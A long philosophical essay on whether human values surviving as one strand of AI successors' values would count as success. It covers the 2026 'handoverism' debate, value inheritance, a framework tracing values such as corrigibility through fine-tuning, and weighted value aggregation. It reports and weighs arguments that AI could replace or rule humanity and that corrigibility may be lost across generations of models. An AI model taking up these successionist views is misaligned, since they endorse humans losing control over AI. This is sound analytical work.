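# Would it count as success if human values survived only as one strand of AI successors' values?

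## The question and what it presupposes

Artificial systems may one day take over from present humans as the main power shaping the future. A being or civilisation that does this is a successor. Its values could include some that people today would recognise as their own and others they would find strange or pointless. Philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether this would be a success, and much of the disagreement is about what standard to judge success by.

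Sigal Samuel reports one answer in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025, Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all. He reasoned that because developers have trained AI on human text, the human spirit will in some sense live on.

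### What the remark depends on

For him to be right, the text must have passed on values as well as information about them. A model that predicts human writing well has to represent what people care about, but a historian can explain Aztec human sacrifice without wanting to practice it. Whether a model comes to pursue any of the values it has read about depends a lot on its later training. People have also written down their cruelty along with their kindness, and a successor that inherited the whole record would have both, so "the human spirit" presumably means some selection from it, which someone or something has to make. That selection also has to last, and a successor that can alter itself or design the next system could lose its original values within a few generations.

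In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets out what would make him more willing to accept AI successors. One condition is consciousness, which he is unsure AIs would have, since in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves and existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also accept AIs more readily if they were clearly many distinct individuals. He thinks that may well happen, though many copies of one model might behave more like a hive mind. He also looks for art, science, philosophy and curiosity, but some of these could arise in an AI without human values. Even a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips, would study physics in order to build better machines, so a successor's scientific achievements would be weak evidence that it had kept anything human.

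Most people would probably balk at the last assumption the researcher needs, that humans matter only as carriers. In a talk at the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at the moment, perhaps not the best torch available. If only the flame matters, nothing is lost by changing torches. Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

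### The dispute of late 2026

Samuel describes this outlook, AI successionism, as highly influential. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) doubts that it is popular or common. Neither writer measured how many people hold it. Samuel was at a gathering that Faggella had filled with sympathisers, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. Teslo did repeatedly encounter a milder idea, in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. That is a handoff, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. Critics usually write "handover", and call the belief in it "handoverism".

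Alexander has given one of the plainest public statements in favour of a handoff. The essay that Teslo quotes imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it wants what it ought to want on their behalf. Alexander would then prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Some supporters add that AIs able to reflect on their values might settle moral questions better than people would.

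In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued against a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry has largely accepted this future because people think it is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. Ball turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

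The quarrel became personal on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will cede authority to superintelligent AI in a safe way, and that often they ought to. Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defending human agency. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had said, too, that people would want to stay in charge in many cases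 even where they decide worse.

Amodei replied within hours. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to "surrender human free will" to AI systems. He specifically denied wanting AI to govern. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, describes a post in which he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". His view of letting AI complete particular tasks is mixed, however. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as finding more autonomy "clearly desirable in many cases", with driving and drug design among his examples. He did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Castro reports that earlier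 that month Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests.

Observers disagree about how much weight to give Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, compared it with Amodei's other public statements and found that it matched them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handoff from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz considers what Amodei has said and Williams considers what it might imply. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handoff, though Teslo had arrived only recently, so the figure may be unreliable.

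All of this concerns control, and a person can take either side without mentioning values. But values matter on both sides. After a handoff, the AI systems' values determine what happens, and humans could lose control even if nobody agreed to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz, he says they will quickly lose control on the current path. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is less bad than a handoff is not building superintelligent AI. Anyone who expects it to be built anyway needs some view about which values would be good enough for it to have.

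### Whose values, and in what state

Value inheritance is the passing of values from humans to successors by a causal route such as training, teaching, copying or shared institutions. An AI that values honesty because its developers trained it on honest conduct has inherited that value. If it instead came to value honesty because liars lose business among other AIs, it has developed a similar value on its own, not inherited one. Human values are a strand of a successor's values when they are among those values but don't make up all of them.

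Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, likens AIs to children in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. The comparison makes partial inheritance look ordinary, since no child adopts all of a parent's values. But it also makes the AI case look better than it is. Children share a human nature with their parents whatever they are taught, so something familiar remains even if the teaching fails, whereas an AI lacks that shared nature.

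"Human values" can mean the values people hold now (their actual values) or the values they would hold if they were better informed and had reflected carefully (their idealised values). Suppose most people approve of a method of fishing because they wrongly believe that fish feel no pain. An AI successor that banned the method would go against people's actual values but might be acting consistently with their idealised ones.

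Both versions are awkward as standards. People's actual values keep changing, so a standard based on them captures only one moment. Samuel makes a similar point about humanity in Vox, writing that "human" has never been a static category and that even the agricultural diet reshaped people's jaws. Idealised values avoid this problem, but nobody can observe them. What people would value after reflection may depend on how much information they get, the order in which they hear the arguments, and who does the reflecting, and two careful people may end up further apart than they began. Idealised values are also easy to abuse as a standard, because a successor that had dropped a human value, or a company that had failed to instil one, could always claim that people would have dropped it too if they had thought harder.

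### If there are moral truths

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants, much as claims about the mass of the Earth are. Antirealists deny this and trace values to the attitudes of those who hold them.

If realism is correct, humans may be wrong about ethics where their successors are right. Distance from human values would then be poor evidence by itself that things had gone badly, and the surviving human strand might be the mistaken part. The successionists whom Samuel met seem to reason this way when they say that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it is therefore wrong to align them with human values. But their argument also requires the successors to discover the moral truths and to care about them. A swindler can know that swindling is wrong and still swindle. Likewise, a very intelligent system might hold every true moral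 belief and have no interest in acting on any of them, so realism allows for wiser successors but doesn't make them likely.

Under antirealism, there is no standard independent of all valuers for judging a successor. "Moral superior" then has to mean superior by someone's values, perhaps closer to what people would endorse after reflection. The question still matters, because people can care a great deal about what happens after them and can be mistaken by their own standards, as in the fishing case. That possibility of error is why idealised values are useful to an antirealist. Samuel's reply to the successionists, that there is no cosmic vantage point from which things get their value, sounds antirealist, although a realist could also say that whatever is good must be good for someone.

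Someone unsure between the two has reason to be cautious either way. Fixing today's values permanently would preserve any errors in them, while letting the human strand disappear would lose whatever it gets right, possibly with nobody left who could notice.

### Yardsticks and judges

People who call a future a success may be judging it by very different standards. The least demanding standard is that the future be better than extinction, which here means that humanity dies out and nothing of value takes its place. Almost any tolerable future meets that standard. A stricter one requires the future to be no worse than the world today. The strictest requires it to be close to the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well.

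The answer also depends on which standard we judge by. Present humans judge by their own values, which may include a special concern for their children, their species and their say in what happens. An impartial standard gives nobody extra weight for being human or for being alive now. This choice is separate from the dispute over realism, since an antirealist can adopt an impartial standard and a realist can believe it is a moral truth that people owe more to their own kind.

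One of the people building AI told Teslo that he expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which is not his preferred outcome but is "much better" than everyone dying. A value function can score this future by how good it is on a given view, with extinction at 0, the world today at 1 and the best feasible future at 100. A judge who shares Teslo's opinion that the promised utopia is closer to dystopia might give AI rule 0.5, which is better than extinction but fails the two stricter tests. Someone who cares more about health and long life than about self-government might give it 3, which is better than today but still far worse than what was possible. An impartial judge would also consider the AIs themselves. If they are conscious and flourish in vast numbers, the same future might score 60 on that judge's scale, but if they feel nothing, their numbers may not raise the score.

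Much of the anger in the present debate is about who should judge the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, in the magazine AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants humanists to take the lead instead. The guest at the symposium also changed the judge when he said "on the cosmic level". By the values of most people now alive, the future he was describing is the end of humanity, even though a successor would remain.

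Three views differ on what a surviving strand would be worth. On the partial-continuity view, success comes in degrees, and a surviving strand can be enough for it. The guest's remark presupposes a generous version of this view. On the fixed-core view, certain human values must survive intact, whatever else changes. On the process view, what matters most is whether values changed legitimately, not which values result.

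## What it can mean for human values to survive as one strand

Human values could survive as one strand of successors' values in several very different ways. Every AI might care a little about people, or a few AIs might care about them completely while most don't care at all.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines a value as a systematic preference, a criterion by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. A few values are absolute, such as the rule that parents should always care for their children. Most are relative and must be weighed against other considerations. Because the definition is about choices, it can apply to a machine without settling whether the machine feels anything.

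### Weight, share and subset

On the weight reading, human values are part of what every successor pursues. Suppose successors score each plan for a planet by the formula V = wH + (1 − w)A. H is how good the plan is by human values and A is how good it is by the successors' other values, both out of 100, and w is the weight on human values, here 0.2. A plan to cover the planet in machinery has H = 10 and A = 95, so it scores 78. A plan that leaves one continent habitable has H = 80 and A = 80, so it scores 80 and the successors choose it. But if sparing the continent lowered A to 75 instead of 80, that plan would score only 76, and the successors would cover the whole planet even though the weight on human values was still 0.2.

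A weight also means nothing until someone sets the scales on which the values are scored. If the successors doubled every A score and left w alone, human values would count for half as much against the rest. Heylighen finds the same problem in ordinary shopping, where nobody can say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the scores should be added at all. Weighting works worst for absolute values. A ban on torture that carries a weight of 0.2 is no longer a ban, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

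On the share reading, some beings hold fully human values and control part of the resources, while the other successors care about different things. For example, people might own one star system out of a hundred, while AIs that only want to calculate prime numbers own the rest. Neither group compromises, so the people can make their system as good by human standards as they are able to, but the other ninety-nine may be worthless by those standards.

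Humans could survive without having any share of control over the future. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of “human extinction”*, imagines posthumans keeping "legacy humans" in pens like sheep, or in their homes like dogs. Those humans would still have human values but would control nothing. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that humans would last long beside posthumans, because they would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. This is a good argument about successors who give human values no weight, but successors who gave them even a modest weight would have some reason to leave the humans alone. Whether humans keep a share may therefore depend on the other successors' values, or on whether humans can defend what they hold.

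On the subset reading, successors keep some human values and drop others. They might still prize honesty and knowledge but have lost all interest in friendship and jokes. How much is lost can depend on which values kept each other in check. In the legend that Heylighen retells, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgot that he also wanted to eat and hug his family, and died miserable and alone. His love of wealth was a real human value, but it ruined him because his wish left out his other values. Heylighen thinks most values are implicit, meaning people rely on them without noticing. If so, nobody could write a full list of human values to check a successor against.

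### Descent and record

On the descent reading, successors' values grew out of human ones but no longer resemble them. In an example Heylighen borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. The AI measures happiness by counting smiling faces and ends up filling the universe with molecule-sized smileys. Its goal came from the programmers' kind intention, but producing smileys is not the same as making people happy.

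Some people seem content for AI successors to descend from humans, whether or not they keep any human values. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Musk did not say in the post what the superintelligence would value. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes in the 2023 article, was similarly cheerful about the human race losing its place to "its own artificial progeny".

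On the record reading, successors know what humans valued but are not moved by it. Such an AI could explain exactly why a bereaved family wants a grave left alone and still dig up the cemetery for copper. If humans had cared about rivers instead of graves, an AI that had inherited their values would protect rivers, whereas this AI would record a different fact about humans and dig in the same places. Its knowledge could still affect what it did, perhaps by helping it bargain with surviving humans, but only as a means to something else. In the formula above, H would appear in the AI's forecasts but have a weight of zero.

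Philosophers of law make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, H. L. A. Hart held that a legal system rests on officials who accept its most basic rules as worth following, an attitude he called "the internal point of view". A foreign lawyer may know the rules better than the officials do and still lack that attitude. If every official became like the foreign lawyer, the rules would still be in the books, but on Hart's account there would no longer be a legal system.

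AI researchers disagree about how much an AI's understanding of human values tells us about whether it cares about them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarizes the dispute. One side points out that getting an AI to grasp common sense once looked very hard and turned out to be fairly easy. Yudkowsky and two colleagues reply that their argument was always about getting an AI to care, and that the understanding shown by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, is no reason to think it cares. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts the distinction but stresses that current AIs learn concepts such as honesty early, since their training begins with a vast amount of human writing.

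Heylighen is more optimistic. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge and use both to pick out what is relevant. But he also thinks these models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. His claim is therefore about tools, and even if it is right, it is weak evidence about what a system would do with the same values once it was making its own decisions.

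Human values survive as a strand only under weight, share and subset, because only then are they still among the successors' values. Under descent, the successors' values came from human values but no longer have the same content. With a record, the successors have information about what humans valued but are not motivated by it. Training on human text, which reassured the researcher at the New York symposium, guarantees at most a record.

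### One thread or one fibre

Successors may have successors of their own, so a strand of human values has to last through many generations. It could last in the way of a thread in which no one fibre has to run the whole length. Ludwig Wittgenstein describes such a thread in section 67 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, which Al Zoubi (2016) quotes at length in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*. To explain why we call such different things "numbers", Wittgenstein says that we extend the concept as we spin a thread, twisting fibre on fibre, and that the thread's strength lies in "the overlapping of many fibres".

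Let S₀ be the set of human values and S₁, S₂ and so on the values of each later generation of successors. An unbroken fibre requires at least one value that belongs to every set. The thread is a much looser requirement, since each set only has to overlap well with the next. In the invented lineage below, each generation drops one value and gains another.

| Generation | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | compassion, honesty, fairness, curiosity |
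| 1 | honesty, fairness, curiosity, symmetry |
| 2 | fairness, curiosity, symmetry, stillness |
| 3 | curiosity, symmetry, stillness, coldness |
| 4 | symmetry, stillness, coldness, prime numbers |

Every generation after the first keeps three of the four values it received, yet the last generation shares none with the humans. Overlap between neighbouring generations is therefore too weak a test by itself of whether human values have survived as a strand.

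Requiring a single value to persist throughout can be too strict, however. Al Zoubi reproduces a diagram by the philosopher R. Bambrough in which five objects each have four out of five features, and each lacks a different one. No feature is common to all five, but any two objects share three. Five successor civilisations could be related in the same way, each lacking a different human value but still recognisably human in its concerns. It would be odd to say that human values had failed to survive because no single value was present in all five.

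Critics of Wittgenstein's account object that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so likeness is too easy to find. A paperclip maximiser, for example, plans ahead and avoids waste, as many people do. Anyone using the thread as a test therefore has to decide in advance which similarities count. Other critics object to the word "family", which Wittgenstein uses for these overlapping likenesses. Relatives belong to a family by descent, even if they look nothing alike. This distinction matters a lot for successors, which could descend from us without having human values as a subset of their own.

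Wittgenstein also considers the reply that something does run through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres, and dismisses it as playing with words. Someone defending the lineage in the table could similarly say that the tradition had survived. That would be true, but people who cared about compassion and honesty were hoping for something else. Wittgenstein was explaining how one word can cover many things, and never claimed that overlap preserves what people care about. That idea is closer to Derek Parfit's theory of personal survival, which relies on chains of psychological connection.

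### Tracing a value through a pipeline

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) offers a more exact way to follow a value through a series of changes. Shkrob had in mind AI systems that developers fine-tune (train further), distil (use to train another model) or copy. A state is one version of a system, with a set of characteristics such as honesty under pressure, and a modification leads from one state to another. For each modification, a relation R links every characteristic in the old state to its descendants in the new one, of which there may be none, one or several.

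To follow a characteristic γ along a path, start with the set L₀ = {γ}. At each step, replace every member of the set with its descendants, so that Lᵢ = R(Lᵢ₋₁), using the relation for that step. Then γ is

- dead if some Lᵢ is empty,
- preserved if every Lᵢ has exactly one member,
- diluted if no Lᵢ is empty but at least one has more than one member.

One of the characteristics in Shkrob's worked example can stand for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The example labels its steps only with letters, but we can suppose that step a is a round of fine-tuning, step b is a distillation and step d is a later update.

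| Stage | Descendants of corrigibility | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | γ₀ | 1 |
| After a | γ₁ | 1 |
| After b | γ₂ | 1 |
| After d | a strong form and a weak form | 2 |

Corrigibility is diluted along this path. If the developers had taken step c instead of b, corrigibility would have had no descendants and been dead after two steps. Honesty is preserved on either path because it has exactly one descendant at every step. Death is permanent within a path, because an empty set has no descendants. If the same value appeared later by another route, it would count as new.

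These terms are easy to misread because they give little information about a value's weight. If the weight of honesty in a system's decisions fell from 0.9 to 0.01, honesty could still have one descendant at each step and count as preserved. A value that counts as diluted might be as strong as ever in both of its descendants. The three statuses therefore suit the subset reading, on which successors either keep a value or lose it.

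Shkrob also measures a lineage's fragility by its cut number, the smallest number of descendants whose absence would end it. Suppose two lineages each have one member at the start and two at every later stage. If the two lines of descent stay separate, ending the lineage requires the loss of two descendants, but if everything that reaches the last stage passes through one descendant in the middle, losing that one is enough. Corrigibility in the example has a cut number of 1, since it all depends on γ₁. Similarly, having many fibres doesn't strengthen Wittgenstein's thread at a point where they all hang from one.

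The framework does not determine which descendant counts as the heir. Shkrob proves that if the strong and weak forms of corrigibility could be swapped throughout the model without changing any state, modification or link, any rule based only on this structure must treat the two alike. Similarly, x² + 1 does not factorise over the real numbers but splits into x − i and x + i over the complex numbers, and nothing in the structure makes either factor the true successor. To choose between the two forms of corrigibility, someone has to describe them in finer detail, bring in a rule from outside or change what is being decided.

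Whoever builds the model also decides what descends from what, so a lenient modeller could draw a link from happiness to molecular smileys and record happiness as preserved. Shkrob treats whether a changed system still has a given property as an empirical question that the framework cannot answer.

The model also doesn't account for values merging. Suppose kindness and politeness share a single descendant, a disposition to avoid complaints. The model counts both as preserved, even though the difference between them is gone. Shkrob thinks merging is as common as splitting in AI pipelines but leaves it to later work, which is a serious limitation for anyone who expects human values to blend with other values. The basic model also assumes that values survive or disappear independently. If an AI stays honest only as long as it also cares about people, the modeller has to build that combination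 into the states beforehand.

Even when every link is given, it can be hard to find out whether some possible sequence of modifications would eliminate a value. Shkrob shows that the problem is NP-complete when no state can recur and PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a value could ever split is much easier.

### Successors who lack what mattered

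Even if human values survived every step, the future might still be a failure by some people's standards. In the 2023 article, Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it has successors, but they lack something they ought to have. If an AI killed everyone and then made paperclips, it would be a successor, so the extinction would not be final, but it would be normative by nearly everyone's standards.

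Consciousness is a common candidate for what successors ought to have. Torres imagines a second world exactly like ours, where people do experiments, write poetry and sit in bars, except that nobody there has any experiences. If values are systematic preferences, human values have survived completely in that world. Those who think nothing has value without consciousness would still call it worthless. Normative extinction is therefore possible even if human values survive as one strand.

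Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that some writers also require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. If the required attribute is being moved by compassion, successors who have only a record of compassion clearly lack it. Successors who give compassion a weight of 0.01 are harder to classify, because the definition doesn't address having an attribute to a small degree. Cases where only a share of successors are moved by compassion are also hard to classify, since Torres does not specify whether all successors need the attribute.

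Torres introduced these distinctions as a critic. Many futurists define humanity to include suitable successors, so by their definition our species could die out without human extinction occurring. Two people who say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things. The philosophical article *‘Humanity’* also finds no clear agreement on what the word means.

Successors can also differ in how they are related to us. In the 2026 article on successionism, Torres distinguishes people who want to build new, autonomous AIs that displace humans from people who want successors to be transformed versions of ourselves, made by enhancing human bodies, merging with machines or uploading minds to computers. Torres puts Sam Altman in the second group because Altman has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Torres expects *Homo sapiens* to die out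 in either case.

For the survival of values, uploading a human mind differs from building a new AI mainly in how the successor gets its values. Someone who uploads their mind starts with the values they already have, assuming the upload works, while the makers of a new AI have to instil values and may fail. This gives transformation an advantage at the start, but it may not last. An upload able to edit its own motives could go through all four changes in the table of generations in an afternoon, and a well-trained AI that was never human might stay compassionate for a million years. Someone who would still rather leave the future to the upload cares about who the successors are as well as what they value.

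## How much a small share or weight for human values is worth

Human values could survive among AI successors' values with only a small weight or share of resources. Successors might give them a tenth of the weight in every decision, or leave people in control of one star system in a hundred. That weight can turn out to be worth nothing, while controlling a hundredth of the stars can be worth nearly as much as controlling all of them. Much depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value.

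### A weight of 10 per cent

The standard case for combining values in a weighted sum comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for an artificial agent that serves several principals, such as people, companies or states. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. According to the theorem, any Pareto-optimal policy for two principals maximises a weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' expected utilities and the weights are fixed.

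The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with the first principal's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. The agent can also toss a coin to choose between two policies, and varying the coin's bias gives every point on the straight line between them, so the points fill a shape with no dents. At any point on the shape's upper right-hand edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the weights, and no point in the shape has a higher weighted sum of the two utilities than the point where the line touches.

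This only works if the principals judge risky options by expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and if the agent can randomise. Harsanyi started from a slightly different condition, that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, a planner acting for them must be too. His original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but other economists have since proved the theorem in several ways. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions a long debate about the theorem's ethical meaning and about fairness. Fairness is a worry here because the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a policy can be Pareto-optimal while leaving one side with nothing.

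Suppose successors devote a fraction x of their resources to human ends and the rest to other ends, and that the same formula turns resources into value for both. How much a 10 per cent weight for human values achieves then depends on that formula.

| How value grows with resources | What the successors maximise | Resources for human ends |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) | none |
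| As the square root | 0.1√x + 0.9√(1 − x) | about 1.2 per cent |
| As the logarithm | 0.1 log x + 0.9 log(1 − x) | 10 per cent |

With linear value, the sum simplifies to 0.9 − 0.8x, which is highest when x is zero. Each unit of resources adds 0.1 if it goes to human ends and 0.9 if it goes elsewhere, no matter how many units have already been allocated, so maximizing the sum leaves nothing for human ends.

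With square roots and logarithms, the first units spent on any end are worth far more than later ones. The successors do best by moving resources towards human ends until one more unit would add the same amount on either side. If x is the share of resources spent on human ends, that happens for square roots when 0.1/√x = 0.9/√(1 − x). Then x is 1/82, and the other ends get 81 times as much as the human ones. For logarithms, it happens when 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x), so x is 0.1. This is the only one of the three cases in which a tenth of the weight brings a tenth of the resources.

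The two sides could also have different kinds of value. Value is bounded if it has an upper limit, so that extra resources eventually add almost nothing. Suppose human value is x/(x + 0.001), where x is the share of resources spent on human ends. It reaches half its limit with a thousandth of the resources. If the successors' other values are linear and human values have a weight of 10 per cent, human ends get just under 1 per cent of the resources, which is enough for about 90 per cent of the possible human value. If instead human values are linear and the successors' other values are bounded in the same way, human ends get about 91 per cent of the resources at the same weight. A small weight can therefore secure most of the possible human value if either side's values level off early enough.

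In the linear case, human values get nothing because each unit of resources would do just as much for the other values, which have more weight. If a unit did more than nine times as much for human values as for the others, human values would get everything. A small weight can also help when a plan does a lot for human values and sets the others back only a little, as with the successors who spared a continent.

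*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's weights are also the same in every situation. Successors that followed the theorem could not give human values a tenth of the weight in decisions about distant asteroids and all of the weight in decisions about Earth. They could still treat Earth with special care, but only if the values being summed already rated it far above the asteroids.

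### When humans and successors expect different things

Agreement about probabilities is perhaps the assumption least likely to hold between humans and their successors. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing the cake's colour. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, whatever its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole of a red cake to Alice and the whole of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance.

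No fixed pair of weights would make the robot act this way after seeing the cake. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must, in effect, multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice ends up with nine times Bob's weight.

Suppose humans made a similar deal with their successors, starting with a weight of 10 per cent, and then something happened that the humans had thought 20 per cent likely and the successors 80 per cent likely. The weight on human values would fall to less than 3 per cent. AIs that forecast better than people would tend to keep gaining weight, under an agreement that people had entered because they expected to benefit from it.

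### Blending three species' values

Successors could also merge two sets of values into a new one, instead of pursuing them side by side. Eliezer Yudkowsky explores this in his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate points about metaethics. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat their own children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Superhappies, who have by far the most advanced technology, cannot tolerate anyone's suffering. They propose to combine the values of all three species until each finds the others acceptable.

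Every species would have to give something up. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became conscious. Babyeaters and humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would come to want more complex kinds of pleasure, as long as they did not lose much pleasure overall, and they would learn to make art that humans liked and develop a sense of humour. Humans and Superhappies would compensate the Babyeaters by having extra infants and eating most of them just before they became conscious.

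Akon, the ship's commander, thinks the offer is remarkably fair. The Superhappies could have imposed their own values and given nothing in return, which is roughly what the crew had planned to do to the Babyeaters. But the Superhappies alone decide how much compensation is enough. When the Babyeaters turn the offer down, the Superhappies destroy their ship and set off to change the rest of the species by force. Harsanyi's theorem would not justify this, since a Pareto-optimal policy can still be much worse for one party than no deal.

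Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, Akon accepts and humanity goes through with the change. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, as do many people on Earth, some of whom kill their children too. Akon pinches himself to feel pain one last time, boards an alien ship and lives happily from then on.

In the second ending, an officer whose job is to judge the crew's sanity stuns Akon before the ship can leave for home. The crew then blow up the star Huygens, which cuts the aliens off from Earth and the other human worlds. Fifteen billion people live in the Huygens colony, and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of its children. The rest of humanity stays as it was. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and stop them from eating conscious children.

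A reader who would accept the offer has to believe that people could lose pain and heartbreak without losing too much of what they care about. Many people would happily give up toothache, but some think grief is part of love, and for them the loss would be much bigger. The reader also has to be willing to eat infants, which most people would find monstrous even if the infants felt nothing. The changed humans would not mind, and Akon expects they would even regret not having done it earlier. But the Superhappies would have altered them to approve, so their approval is poor evidence that accepting was right.

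The consequences of refusing also matter. Before anyone thinks of Huygens, the crew consider blowing up the star at the meeting place. That would save humanity from being changed, but it would also leave the Babyeaters' children to die in agony indefinitely. A reader who put serious weight on those children could accept the offer for their sake while still hating what it did to humans. In the second ending, the children get help either way, and the choice is between altering everyone and killing most of the people in one colony. Someone who cares only about the number of lives would probably accept the alteration, while someone who holds the fixed-core view might still refuse.

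A blend may also keep changing after humans have agreed to it. If the Superhappies gave every species an equal say, humanity's share would fall from a third to a tenth after the Superhappies met seven more species.

The three species could instead have divided the stars among themselves and kept their own values. Such a division works best when no party minds what the others do in their own territory. It fails in the story because the Superhappies want to end pain everywhere and humans want to save the Babyeaters' children.

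### A share of 1 per cent

Evaluating a small share requires a more exact version of the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, offers one in its essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). On this scale, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent.

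These percentages measure how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 30 per cent of a best feasible future if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of that best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. It need not contain 30 per cent of the maximum happiness or number of people.

Suppose people with fully human values control a share s of all resources and use it as well as they can, and the rest is neither good nor bad by their standards. The table compares linear value with the bounded formula s/(s + 0.001).

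| Human share of resources | Linear value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 99 per cent |

A 1 per cent share is enough for a near-best future on the bounded view, but falls far short of even a mostly-great one on the linear view. Someone with linear values should give up a guaranteed 1 per cent share for a 2 per cent chance of getting everything, even with a 98 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would probably think that reckless, which is some evidence that their values are not linear.

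A share is also much safer than a weight when value is linear. A 10 per cent share is worth 10 per cent of the whole because nobody can outbid its owners, whereas a 10 per cent weight was worth nothing in the earlier calculation. People with linear values should therefore prefer owning a little outright to having a small say in everything, as long as they can defend what they own.

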